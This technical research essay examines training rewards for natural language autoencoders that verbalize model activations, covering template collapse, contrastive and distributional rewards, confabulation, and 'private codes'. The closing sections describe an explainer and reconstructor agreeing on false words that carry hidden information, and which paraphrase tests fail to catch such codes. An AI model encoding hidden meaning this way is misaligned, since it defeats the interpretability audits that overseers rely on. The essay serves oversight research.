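One way to keep GRPO from settling on a single outcome is to divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group. On a grid with several equally good end points, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version reached them all. To apply this to an NLA, someone would have to decide which explanations count as the same outcome, because sampled texts rarely match word for word. The method also assumes that rewards aren't negative, but an NLA's rewards usually are. Dividing −0.5 by a frequency of one in four gives −2, so a rare explanation would be penalized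 more than a common one with the same original reward.

Preference data may also cause mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) attributes the collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. A reconstruction reward involves no raters, so this bias shouldn't affect NLAs directly. It could enter if a trainer added scores from a judge model that had learned human preferences.

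Measurements of real models don't support a single cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters through each stage of training, and measures how much the meanings of 16 answers to the same prompt differ. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
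|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruction-following model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning changed variety the least, even though the first two models had no KL penalty at that stage. Longer training might have had a larger effect, and those two models had already lost much of their variety by then. By contrast, *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites research in which models asked for a random draw converged on one answer, more strongly after every stage of training. The results may differ because the models were given different tasks.

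The Olmo study also found that the answers came to mean nearly the same thing, while their wording stayed as varied or became more varied. In creative writing, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so metrics that only count words would not have detected the change.

### The Carthage experiments

The clearest evidence from explainers is more encouraging. The independent researchers who trained an NLA on false descriptions also tested whether reinforcement learning would preserve a pointless habit. They added a line associated with the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", to every description Claude wrote for the warm start. They chose it because this view was very unlikely to be present in the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, so any mention of it would almost certainly come from the warm-start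 descriptions.

After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its explanations. The sentence is a pure content template because it is the same for every activation. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about an eighth of the run.

They then made the habit harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One description compared the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% by step 100 and 0.6% by step 200. When training ended at step 780, 2 explanations in 1,000 still mentioned it, without affection, and one of those mentions was of a Carthage College.

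The experiments used one small model and a theme unrelated to the texts. But they show that the reconstruction reward can quickly remove stock phrases that an NLA learned from its warm start.

### Why constant text disappears

A sentence that appears in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, but that alone doesn't lead training to remove it. An ideal reconstructor would ignore the sentence, so the reward would be the same with or without it, and training would leave the sentence as likely as it is under the reference model.

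The researchers point to the length limit, which was 150 tokens in these experiments. The Carthage sentence takes up about a dozen of them, which the verbalizer could spend on words that vary with the activation. In a constructed version, the reference adds the sentence 99% of the time, and leaving it out makes room for a detail that raises the reward by 0.01:

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
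| No length limit, so no gain from leaving it out | Sentence in 99% of explanations | 99% |
| Length limit, so a gain of 0.01 | 97% | 0.4% |

The limit creates an incentive for the verbalizer to drop the sentence, but the penalty must be weak enough not to outweigh that incentive.

The sentence's position at the end may also have helped. Whenever an explanation ran long, the length limit would have cut off that sentence first. Groups would then have contained explanations with and without it, as GRPO needs. A stock opening might take longer to disappear, because the limit never cuts it off.

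The same reasoning applies to the metaphors. "List-completion momentum" gives the reconstructor as much information as the version with merchant networks, in fewer words. The researchers add that many of the metaphors were forced or made no sense, which probably also made training more likely to remove them.

A length limit discourages stock text only if the verbalizer can extract more information from the activation to put in its place. Otherwise, filler doesn't make reconstruction worse. This may be why the Gemma NLA still writes two opening paragraphs that barely affect reconstruction. The KL penalty may also help preserve them.

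Stock claims that are partly informative should be harder to remove than the Carthage sentence. "A passage building towards an important word" is informative about the activation if the verbalizer uses it only for unfinished phrases. If it applies to half of all activations, it can carry up to one bit, which may justify using a few tokens. False claims can also survive, as they did in the NLA trained on false descriptions, if they vary with the activation in a way the reconstructor can use.

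### Why the format survives

The warm start's layout persists through reinforcement learning, perhaps because a format, unlike the Carthage sentence, can make the rest of the explanation more useful. The label in 'Final token "wheat"' shows the reconstructor where the word occurs, whereas "wheat" alone could be the topic of the text. The label takes only two words and can be used with any token.

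The reconstructor also learned to read this layout during its own warm start. A new layout might eventually work as well, but it would probably do worse at first, and GRPO would penalize it for that. Some parts of the format may persist only because changing them wouldn't increase the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in their explanations, FVE fell only slightly, so the order seems to matter little.

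A trainer could check whether a repeated phrase is useful by deleting it from a set of explanations and briefly retraining the reconstructor on the shortened texts. If FVE on new examples recovers fully, the phrase added nothing to the reconstruction. Without the retraining, FVE might drop only because the reconstructor was trained on texts that contained the phrase.

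## Rewards that favour explanations specific to one activation

An ideal reward for discouraging stock phrases would measure how far a text narrows down which activation produced it. For a single activation and explanation, pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this:

PMI(h, z) = log p(z | h) − log p(z) = log p(h | z) − log p(h)

The first difference compares how likely the explainer is to write z for this activation with how likely it is to write z in general. The second compares how likely the activation is with and without z. The two differences are equal by Bayes' rule, and their average over all activations and explanations is the mutual information, I(h;z). A text that the explainer writes equally often for every activation has a PMI of zero, even if it is true.

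All explanations of one activation share the same log p(h), so a reward that compares them only has to estimate log p(h | z). The standard NLA reward is a crude estimate of this kind. Lek and colleagues point out that for vectors of unit length, the negative squared error equals, up to scale and a constant, the log-likelihood of a distribution with a single peak at the reconstructed direction. The other designs use different estimates:

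| Reward | Formula | What a generic text earns | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point reconstruction | −‖h − AR(z)‖² | The reward for returning the average direction | None |
| PMI | log p(z∣h) − log p(z) | 0 | The explainer scores each text under many activations |
| Contrastive | Log-probability of picking h out of N candidates | −log N | Comparisons between vectors, which are nearly free |
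| Distribution likelihood | Lower bound on log p(h∣z) | About what h would score with no text | A new kind of reconstructor, run at many noise levels |

### Pointwise mutual information and MILAN

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues used PMI to describe parts of neural networks in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their system, MILAN, describes neurons in vision models. For each neuron, it collects the image regions E that activate the neuron most strongly, then searches for the description d with the highest value of

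log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

A captioning model trained on human descriptions of such regions estimates the first term, and a language model estimates the second. The weight λ controls how heavily the system penalizes descriptions that are common overall.

The same rule would change the output in the constructed dataset from the section on supervised fine-tuning. There, greedy decoding produced a generic phrase with a probability of 50% instead of the right description, which had a probability of 17%. The generic phrase made up 60% of all labels and the right description 1%, so their PMIs are log(0.50/0.60) = −0.2 and log(0.17/0.01) = 2.8. With any λ above about 0.27, the rule would select the right description without further training.

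A large λ can favour strange wording. Suppose an explainer writes an odd sentence once in a million samples for this activation and once in a billion on average. That sentence has a PMI of 6.9 nats, more than twice that of the right description. MILAN's weighting limits this effect.

PMI seems better suited to choosing among finished explanations than to serving as a training reward. In each training iteration, Bazzani and Mossing sample eight explanations for each of 256 activations, so the standard reward requires the reconstructor to read 2,048 texts. PMI would require 524,288 passes through the explainer to score every text under every activation, or 16,384 if each text were compared with only eight activations. An explainer trained on PMI could also raise its score with changes in wording that no reader would notice.

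### A contrastive reward with eight candidates

A contrastive reward turns the matching test into a training signal. The reconstructor converts the explanation into a vector, and the reward depends on whether that vector is closer to the right activation than to others. If s₁ is its cosine similarity to the right activation and s₂ to s_N are its similarities to the wrong ones, the reward is

r = log( exp(s₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

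The sum includes the correct activation. The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the reward, and is separate from the sampling temperature used to generate text.

In a constructed example with eight candidates and τ = 0.1, a generic text has the same similarity to every activation, and a specific text is somewhat closer to its own:

| Text | Similarity to its own activation | Similarity to the other seven | Squared error | Contrastive reward |
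|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −2.08 |
| Specific, random negatives | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Specific, hard negatives | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 | −1.82 |

The generic text gets a reward of log(1/8) = −2.08. For the specific text with random negatives, the difference of 0.30 divided by 0.1 is 3, so each wrong candidate has e⁻³ = 0.05 times the weight of the right one, and the reward is −log(1 + 7 × 0.05) = −0.30. The squared error for unit vectors is 2 − 2s₁, which doesn't depend on the other candidates and differs by only 0.10 between the two texts (0.60 and 0.50).

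The wider gap doesn't necessarily make training faster, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In a group of only these two texts, both rewards would produce the same advantages. The choice of reward matters more when it changes which text ranks higher. Suppose a specific text gets one detail wrong and its similarity to its own activation falls to 0.68, while its similarity to the others stays at 0.45. Point reconstruction then gives the generic text a better score, with an error of 0.60 against 0.64. The contrastive reward still scores the specific text much higher, at −0.53 against −2.08.

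The reward also affects whether an explainer should guess when it is unsure. If it describes a wrong candidate, with a similarity of 0.75 to that candidate and 0.45 to all the others, its reward is −3.30, which is worse than for the generic text. A specific guess has a higher average reward than the generic text only if it is right more than 41% of the time. Under point reconstruction, the same guess would have to be right 83% of the time, because a wrong one has an error of 1.10. Both rewards can favour generic text when the explainer can't read the detail, but point reconstruction does so more strongly in this example.

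Changing the temperature moves this threshold:

| τ | Generic | Specific, random negatives | Specific, hard negatives | How often a guess must be right (random negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.08 | −1.82 | −2.05 | 14% |
| 0.1 | −2.08 | −0.30 | −1.82 | 41% |
| 0.01 | −2.08 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 93% |

A low temperature is useful with hard negatives because it turns a small difference in similarity into a clear difference in reward. But it also penalizes wrong guesses heavily, which could push the explainer back to stock phrases when it is uncertain. It also magnifies chance effects of wording. If a generic text had a similarity of 0.71 to its own activation and 0.70 to the rest, its reward would rise by 0.09 at τ = 0.1 and by 0.81 at τ = 0.01.

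Research on emergent communication, which studies how artificial agents develop shared signals, offers an alternative without a temperature. Denamganaï describes NLA training as a game in which a listener reconstructs what the speaker saw, and contrasts it with a game in which the listener picks it out from distractors. A typical loss for the second game is the hinge loss,

loss = Σⱼ max(0, γ − s₁ + sⱼ)

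where the sum covers only the wrong candidates. With a margin γ of 0.1, the generic text has a loss of 0.70. The specific text has a loss of zero against random negatives and 0.49 against hard ones. Once a text beats every wrong candidate by the margin, this loss provides no reason to add more detail.

No published study seems to have trained an activation explainer with a contrastive reward over other activations. The example shows how the reward ranks texts, but not whether training with it would produce explanations that help an auditor.

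### Choosing the negatives

With N candidates, an explanation's contrastive reward can exceed that of a generic text by at most log N, which is 2.08 nats for eight candidates and 5.55 for 256. A training batch already contains many activations, so using them as random negatives takes almost no extra compute. However, random negatives may add little to ordinary reconstruction training. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev trained an explainer with ordinary reconstruction, then converted one description of each of 1,000 activations back into a vector. The nearest activation was the original 95.7% of the time, and the original was among the nearest five 99.1% of the time.

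Hard negatives leave the explainer more to learn, but it may tell them apart in an unhelpful way. If the candidates all come from different medical texts, quoting the last few words would be enough to identify the right one. Bazzani and Mossing note that repeating the context word for word satisfies the reconstruction objective, and a contrastive reward would have the same weakness. Requiring the candidates to end with the same words would make that shortcut less useful.

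Activations from fine-tuned copies of a model could be even better negatives. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used copies that read identical text but concealed different words. If activations from the "ship" and "snow" copies were the negatives for the "moon" copy, an explanation that only quoted the text would earn no more reward than a stock phrase. The activations would have to come from positions where the copies differ in a readable way.

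Negatives could also target information that contributes little to reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about mathematical methods may disappear late in training because other information contributes more to reconstruction. Using pairs of similar problems that the model solved by different methods as negatives would restore the reward for mentioning the method.

A false negative is a "wrong" candidate that the explanation also describes correctly. If one of the seven random negatives in the example were nearly a duplicate of the right activation, with a similarity of 0.75 to the specific text, the reward would fall from −0.30 to −0.83. If all seven were duplicates, it would fall to −2.08, the same as for a generic text. GRPO compares explanations of the same activation, so much of this penalty cancels out if every explanation in a group is scored against the same negatives.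 The reward still favours mentioning whatever separates the duplicates, however trivial. A trainer could exclude candidates whose activations are almost identical to the right one and check the remaining hard pairs with a probe.

Even well-chosen negatives only reward identification. The criticism that Šekrst and Geld make of reconstruction therefore applies here too.

### Why the average activation is not enough

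Point reconstruction has another limitation, which better negatives wouldn't remove. Lek and colleagues show that it can't reward certain kinds of information even if the reconstructor is perfect. Suppose H is a random activation of unit length and μ(z) is the average of all activations that could have produced the text z. The best possible reconstruction then has an expected squared error of

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

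The text affects the error only through the average, so a text that rules out many activations but leaves the average unchanged earns no extra reward.

Their example has four equally likely activations in two dimensions, pointing right, left, up and down. The text "horizontal" rules out up and down, which is one bit of information. But right and left average to zero, as do all four directions. The expected error is 2 with or without the text.

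A contrastive reward based on the reconstructed vector would have the same problem. A vector pointing right would be close to the right-hand activation but far from the left-hand one, and no single vector is closer to both of them than to the activations pointing up and down. To avoid this, the scorer would have to read the text together with each candidate activation instead of first reducing the text to one vector.

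This could matter when an explanation says the model holds a strong opinion but not which side it takes. If the two sides had roughly opposite effects on the activation, point reconstruction would give the statement little credit. Lek and colleagues don't measure how much information of this kind real explanations contain, so it's hard to say how often this matters in practice.

### How Flow-NLA rewards a distribution

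Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, replaces the point estimate with a model of all the activations that fit the text. They add random noise ε to the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

and train the reconstructor to remove it using the text. A larger b means more noise. The noisy vector gives a partial view of the activation, and a useful text helps to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

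In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy observation, after dividing by a, is (0.55, 0.50), which is nearly as close to up as to right. At the example's noise level (b/a = 0.6), right has a probability of about 51% and up about 44%. The best estimate of the activation is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to 0.01. The text therefore helps here, although it doesn't change the average.

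The reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost all signal). This reward is a lower bound on log p(h | z), apart from a term that is the same for every explanation of that activation. With ideal denoisers, it favours "horizontal" over an uninformative text by nearly the full bit (log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats).

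Using a range of noise levels matters because the extremes are uninformative. With very little noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the text, and with nothing but noise, it can only use the average, as in point reconstruction. In an early version that used one random noise level per reward, the gap in error between right and wrong explanations was 0.003 with very little noise and 0.625 with a lot. In the final version, about 96% of the variance that ranks competing explanations comes from λ between −4 and 4.

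Training was harder to stabilize because the distribution of explanations changed whenever the verbalizer changed its writing. Over the first 200 updates on Qwen, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on the verbalizer's new explanations but only 5.7 on its old ones. Lek and colleagues therefore calculated rewards with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, so that the reward changed gradually.

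They also tried the energy score, a reward that generates 16 possible activations from each text and compares them with the real one. During training, the variance of the generated activations outside the main directions fell from 96% to 78% of the real activations' variance, while FVE rose from 32% to 50%. The reconstructor got better at predicting the average but worse at representing the alternatives, which defeated the purpose of the reward. The denoising reward doesn't depend on generated activations, and its reconstructor's spread outside the main directions converged to the correct value.

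### What Flow-NLA changed on three models

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that they had trained themselves. A judge read only the explanation and tried to identify properties of the source text, pick its true continuation from ten options, and predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification:

| Target model | Reward | Properties of the text | Continuation | Target's response |
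|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Point reconstruction | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Point reconstruction | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Apertus 8B | Point reconstruction | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 |

The first two score columns show the percentage correct, and the last shows an F1 score averaged over the three kinds of response. Flow-NLA is not consistently better or worse. The largest differences are in the last column, which is based on only 248 conversations.

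Flow-NLA didn't improve hard-negative separation either, the most relevant measure for template collapse. Its main benefits were fewer unsupported claims and better writing. The judge counted 0.75 to 0.99 writing defects per explanation, such as unfinished sentences and repetition, compared with 1.38 to 1.63 for point reconstruction.

The theory shows that point reconstruction can miss information, but these results suggest that correcting this does little to make explanations from current NLAs more specific. Real explanations may contain little information that leaves the average unchanged. The verbalizer may also rarely write such information, in which case no reward could reinforce it.

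### Reinforcement learning on activation differences

Another way to favour specific explanations is to remove what activations have in common before verbalizing them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) runs the same prompt through a base model and a fine-tuned copy, subtracts one activation from the other, and gives the difference to an NLA. Ideally, the explanation then describes only what fine-tuning changed.

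A standard NLA can already detect some of these differences, but its format labels can mislead an auditor even when some of the explanations contain the answer. In one audit of models fine-tuned to give harmful advice on subjects such as money and medicine, nearly every explanation opened with a label for the genre and format, but only some mentioned the subject of the training. The auditing agent treated the repeated labels as the main finding. Its reports averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for an agent with an activation oracle and 1.80 for one that could only query the models.

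The researchers then trained the NLA further on differences. They had 20 fine-tuned copies of each base model, each concealing a different word. They used six copies for training, seven for choosing settings, and seven for the final test. The reward for an explanation v of a difference vector was

r = −2(1 − cos(v̂, difference)) + α·m

where v̂ is the reconstruction from v, and m is 1 if the explanation contains the right word and 0 otherwise. Most of the training data came from word analogies such as king − man + woman, where the right word is "queen". As GRPO needs groups with both successes and failures, the researchers chose token positions where the original NLA named the hidden word some of the time.

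With α = 1, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the hidden word in 35.8% of explanations for the seven test models, up from 9.2% before training, although it had never trained on these words. It usually named another model's word less than 2% of the time, so it hadn't just learned to list likely nouns. The exception was "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6% of explanations for some models with other hidden words. The naming rate rose substantially for five of the seven words, but "flag" and "flame" remained rare. For Gemma 3 12B, the overall rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still almost never named the words it had almost never named before training.

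The result depended heavily on the size of the bonus. With α = 0.5, recovery of the hidden words showed little lasting improvement, and nearly 100% of explanations at almost all positions described a secret or a guessing game. That description fit every fine-tuned model, so it didn't help tell them apart. This meets the definition of template collapse within this group of models, though the researchers don't use the term. A likely reason is that every difference vector contained the habit of concealment, so mentioning it always improved reconstruction, and the bonus was too weak to outweigh this. Raising the bonus to α = 2 made training less stable.

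The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each guessed word that was hidden in a different training model. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a contrastive reward for an activation explainer, since it rewards the right answer and penalizes the alternatives. Recovery at positions in the user's message reached about 45% within 100 steps, then fell to about the level reached without the penalty. In the third pass through the data, explanations mentioned the guessing game much more often. The researchers suggest that wrong guesses now reduced the reward so much that describing the game was safer, which is what we would expect from an unsure explainer, given the eight-candidate example.

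The method requires fine-tuned models whose hidden words are known, so an auditor couldn't use this bonus to look for an unknown behaviour. But the improvement on new words suggests that an explainer can learn a general skill from this training, at least on Qwen.

### What discriminative rewards did for image captions

Researchers have tested contrastive rewards more thoroughly on image captioning, where models similarly produced stock descriptions. A caption such as "a man standing in a room" fits thousands of photographs. A self-retrieval reward is higher when another model can use the caption to find the right photograph among many.

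*Discriminability Objective for Training Descriptive Captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) added a term of this kind to ordinary caption training. People found the resulting captions much better for telling images apart, and standard measures of caption quality also improved. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) had similar success in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, which also used uncaptioned photographs as negatives. They chose moderately similar photographs instead of the most similar ones, a compromise that would also make sense for activations.

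In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues trained a captioner to help a fixed retrieval model find the right image. After this training, its captions resembled human ones slightly less on the dataset it had originally learned from, but more on other datasets. In one test, people could pick out the right image more easily from these captions than from the original human-written ones. This suggests that rewarding specificity can produce better descriptions than the ones a model learned from, when those are too general. Later work found that such training can also encourage false details.

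The main reason for caution is that the captioning researchers had a good independent scorer: retrieval models learn from huge numbers of images with human-written captions, and people can check the results by looking. Activations have no comparable scorer, since an NLA's reconstructor learns alongside its verbalizer. A frozen reconstructor would be more independent but would miss some real improvements in the verbalizer's writing. When Lek and colleagues tested one on Qwen, it still scored explanations from update 200 above the initial ones (0.466 against 0.332), so it can provide at least a partial check.

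The scorer can also use shortcuts. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a language model plays several rounds of a game in which it picks the described photograph out of four. With fixed labels for the photographs, the model could have matched new descriptions to old ones without looking at the images. The researchers therefore showed the images again in a different order, but accuracy was poor until they trained the model on games in that format. A language model that picks between activations or source texts would need similar checks.

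### A proposed order of trials

Nobody has compared these rewards directly on activation explainers, so the following order is a proposal. It starts with the cheapest trials:

1. **Re-rank existing explanations.** Sample 16 explanations for each activation and choose one by PMI. If an independent reader can match the chosen explanations to their source texts better than randomly chosen ones, with similar texts as the wrong options, the explainer already writes specific text that a better reward could reinforce. If not, the warm start probably needs attention first, for example by filtering vague labels as Meng and colleagues did.

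2. **Add a contrastive term with random negatives.** Continue training a finished NLA for a short period, using the other activations in the batch as negatives and a temperature of about 0.1. Bazzani and Mossing's judge reward is a useful model for the weighting. They added β(s − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, where s is a judge's accuracy score from 1 to 9, and chose β so that the new term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. They applied it for only 50 iterations, and a separate measure of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. A second copy of the NLA should train for just as long without the contrastive term, to show whether any improvement comes from the extra training.

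3. **Introduce hard negatives gradually.** Replace a quarter of the random negatives with activations from texts on the same topic that end with the same words, then increase the share. If explanations become vaguer, raise the temperature or remove pairs that a probe can't tell apart.

4. **Use fine-tuned copies as negatives.** These would test whether the reward can teach the explainer to describe something other than the text. Some of the copies should be kept for testing, as in the experiment on activation differences.

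5. **Try a distributional reward.** Flow-NLA needs a new reconstructor and more careful training, and it hasn't yet made explanations more specific. It would make more sense if the earlier trials showed that a single reconstructed vector was missing information that an independent reader could find in the explanations.

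## How specificity rewards lead to invented details and private codes

A reward for specificity favours any wording that helps a scorer tell activations apart, whether the wording is true or false. An explainer can therefore avoid template collapse by writing distinctive but wrong details.

### Why false details earn reward

Suppose an explainer can make only one claim about a text. It can name the theme, out of eight equally common ones, and be right 64% of the time, or name the main person, out of 1,000 equally common names, and be right 24% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the theme provides 1.05 bits of information about the text and the name provides 1.6 bits. A reward for information would favour the name, even though it is wrong 76% of the time.

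False wording is even more useful to a reconstructor if the mistakes are consistent. Denamganaï's proof about swapped words shows that a verbalizer and reconstructor can agree on false words without losing any score. Such an agreement can start by accident. In a constructed example, story A is about a compass and story B is about a rope, and their activations are single numbers, +1 and −1. The verbalizer describes both stories with one of two wrong words, "mirror" or "lamp". By chance, it writes "mirror" for 55% of A stories and 45% of B stories. The reconstructor's best estimate after "mirror" is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and after "lamp" it is −0.1:

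| "Mirror" for A / for B | Estimate after "mirror" | Squared error on A after "mirror" | Squared error on A after "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 4 |

"Mirror" already earns a higher reward for A in the first row, so training makes it more common there. The reconstructor then relies on it more, which widens the difference in reward. "Compass" could eventually earn as high a reward, but the verbalizer would first have to produce it and the reconstructor learn what it meant. The KL penalty helps only if the reference model already assigns a higher probability to the true word.

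### Accuracy by level of detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller Claude model check each claim against the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. According to the independent researchers who trained an NLA on false descriptions, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

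This pattern doesn't show that the reward causes the errors, because a theme is easier to guess than a name, and the activation may contain the theme but not the name. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* provides the evidence that reconstruction depends on false specifics. Its author trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B and found that about 90% of its specific claims had no support in the source text. The author then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways and ran them through the unchanged reconstructor. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The difference was larger for a public NLA from Anthropic (0.394 against 0.103).

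This result may still be consistent with Dingeto's finding that reconstruction depended on only about 2% of specific claims, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time. The forum post's author changed all the specifics together, so many small effects could add up. At least one of the post's replacements, "Bing Maps" to a payment service, also changed the topic as well as the name. The post is good evidence that specific words matter collectively, but it probably overstates how much of their effect is separate from the theme.

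### Does training increase confabulation?

Lek and colleagues measured confabulation with a judge that splits each explanation into claims and compares them with the source text. The judge ignores predictions about what comes next and claims about the model's hidden computation. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a statement about someone's real name, but gave the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

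As reconstruction improved during training, unsupported claims and writing defects both became more common. The correlation between FVE and an index combining the two was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence about confabulation than they appear, because any two quantities that rise over training will correlate, and because the index averages the proportional increases in its two parts. Writing defects roughly doubled or more, while the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level. Most of the increase in the index must therefore come from worse writing.

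Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found instead that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. The two groups used different judges and texts, and Lek and colleagues also count claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. But their judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the independent researchers used a different one and also saw accuracy fall on Qwen2.5-7B. Confabulation may rise more in NLAs for small open models than in those for Claude.

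Another possibility is that explanations come to contain more specific claims. Suppose the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy figures for themes, entities and details stay the same throughout training. If half of its claims are about themes and a quarter each about entities and details, 45% of all claims are true. If training shifts the mix to 20% themes and 40% each for entities and details, only 34% are true. Tracking each kind of claim separately during training would show whether this happens.

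Flow-NLA, which rewards explanations for narrowing down a distribution of activations, kept the share of unsupported claims near or below its level after the warm start. The table gives the percentage of checked claims that were unsupported or contradicted late in training:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Point reconstruction, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
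| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Most claims still lack support under Flow-NLA, and it's unclear which part of the method helped. Its rewards came from a running average of the reconstructor, and that averaging alone could slow the feedback that lets a false word take hold. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs limit what they can conclude about what caused the improvement.

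### Private codes in a world with known facts

On real text, it's hard to tell whether a false detail is a harmless guess or something the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto avoided this by training small target models on 120,000 invented stories that followed a template with five slots. A name, a place and an object came before the point where Dingeto read the activation, and an activity and an ending came after it. The activation couldn't contain the activity or the ending, because they came later and were random.

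Dingeto then trained a verbalizer and reconstructor on these activations, and changed each word in the explanations to see how much the reconstruction score fell. One explanation had a score of 0.94 out of 1:

| Slot | True value | Explanation | Fall in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
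| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three false words affected the reconstruction, but the only true word had almost no effect. Dingeto calls such false wording a private code if the reconstruction depends on it only because the verbalizer and reconstructor trained together. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, three on stories and two on a similar set of marketplace scenes. The share of claims that affected reconstruction was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true, so at least that percentage of claims affected reconstruction despite being false.

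Dingeto showed that the codes were private by swapping in an independent reconstructor. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same result.

These conditions made codes easy to form. The warm start taught the verbalizer to fill all five slots, so it couldn't leave one out or write "somewhere outdoors". It had to name an activity even though the activation couldn't contain that information, which left the slot free to carry something else. The verbalizer was also trained to imitate the best of several sampled explanations, instead of with GRPO. The experiment shows that codes can develop without anyone rewarding secrecy, but not how common they are in larger NLAs.

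### What paraphrase tests can rule out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by rewriting their NLAs' explanations and measuring the change in FVE. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the Claude NLAs don't hide much information in word order, punctuation or the choice between synonyms.

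Successful reconstruction after a meaning-preserving rewrite is weaker evidence against the kind of code that Dingeto found, because the rewrite leaves false meanings in place. If "mirror" stands for a compass, a French translation would say "miroir", and a reconstructor that reads French could still decode it.

Two other rewrites did lower FVE substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. One made the explanation coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other summarized it in two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a loss because both rewrites remove information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so it would be useful to know whether the reconstructor was relying on the false ones. They could test this by repeating the coherence rewrite with an independent reconstructor. If removing the claims lowers FVE only with the original reconstructor,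 the claims were probably part of a private code.

### Why rewarding grounded claims failed

An obvious remedy is to reward grounded claims, the ones that the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto tried this on the released Qwen NLA, once by imitating the best samples and once with GRPO. Both methods raised the reward, which measured grounding clause by clause, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. At the middle threshold, the grounded share was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after imitation and 2.0% after GRPO, with all differences within the margin of error.

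The verbalizer had merged and restructured its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. For example, a verbalizer might start with "The text is about a surgeon" and "She works in Leeds", then merge them into "The text is about a surgeon in Leeds". Replacing the merged clause removes both facts at once, so the clause looks more grounded even though neither fact matters more than before.

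Even a grounding reward that worked as intended would strengthen private codes along with true claims, unless a separate check for truth excluded the codes. A private code is grounded by definition, because the reconstruction depends on it.

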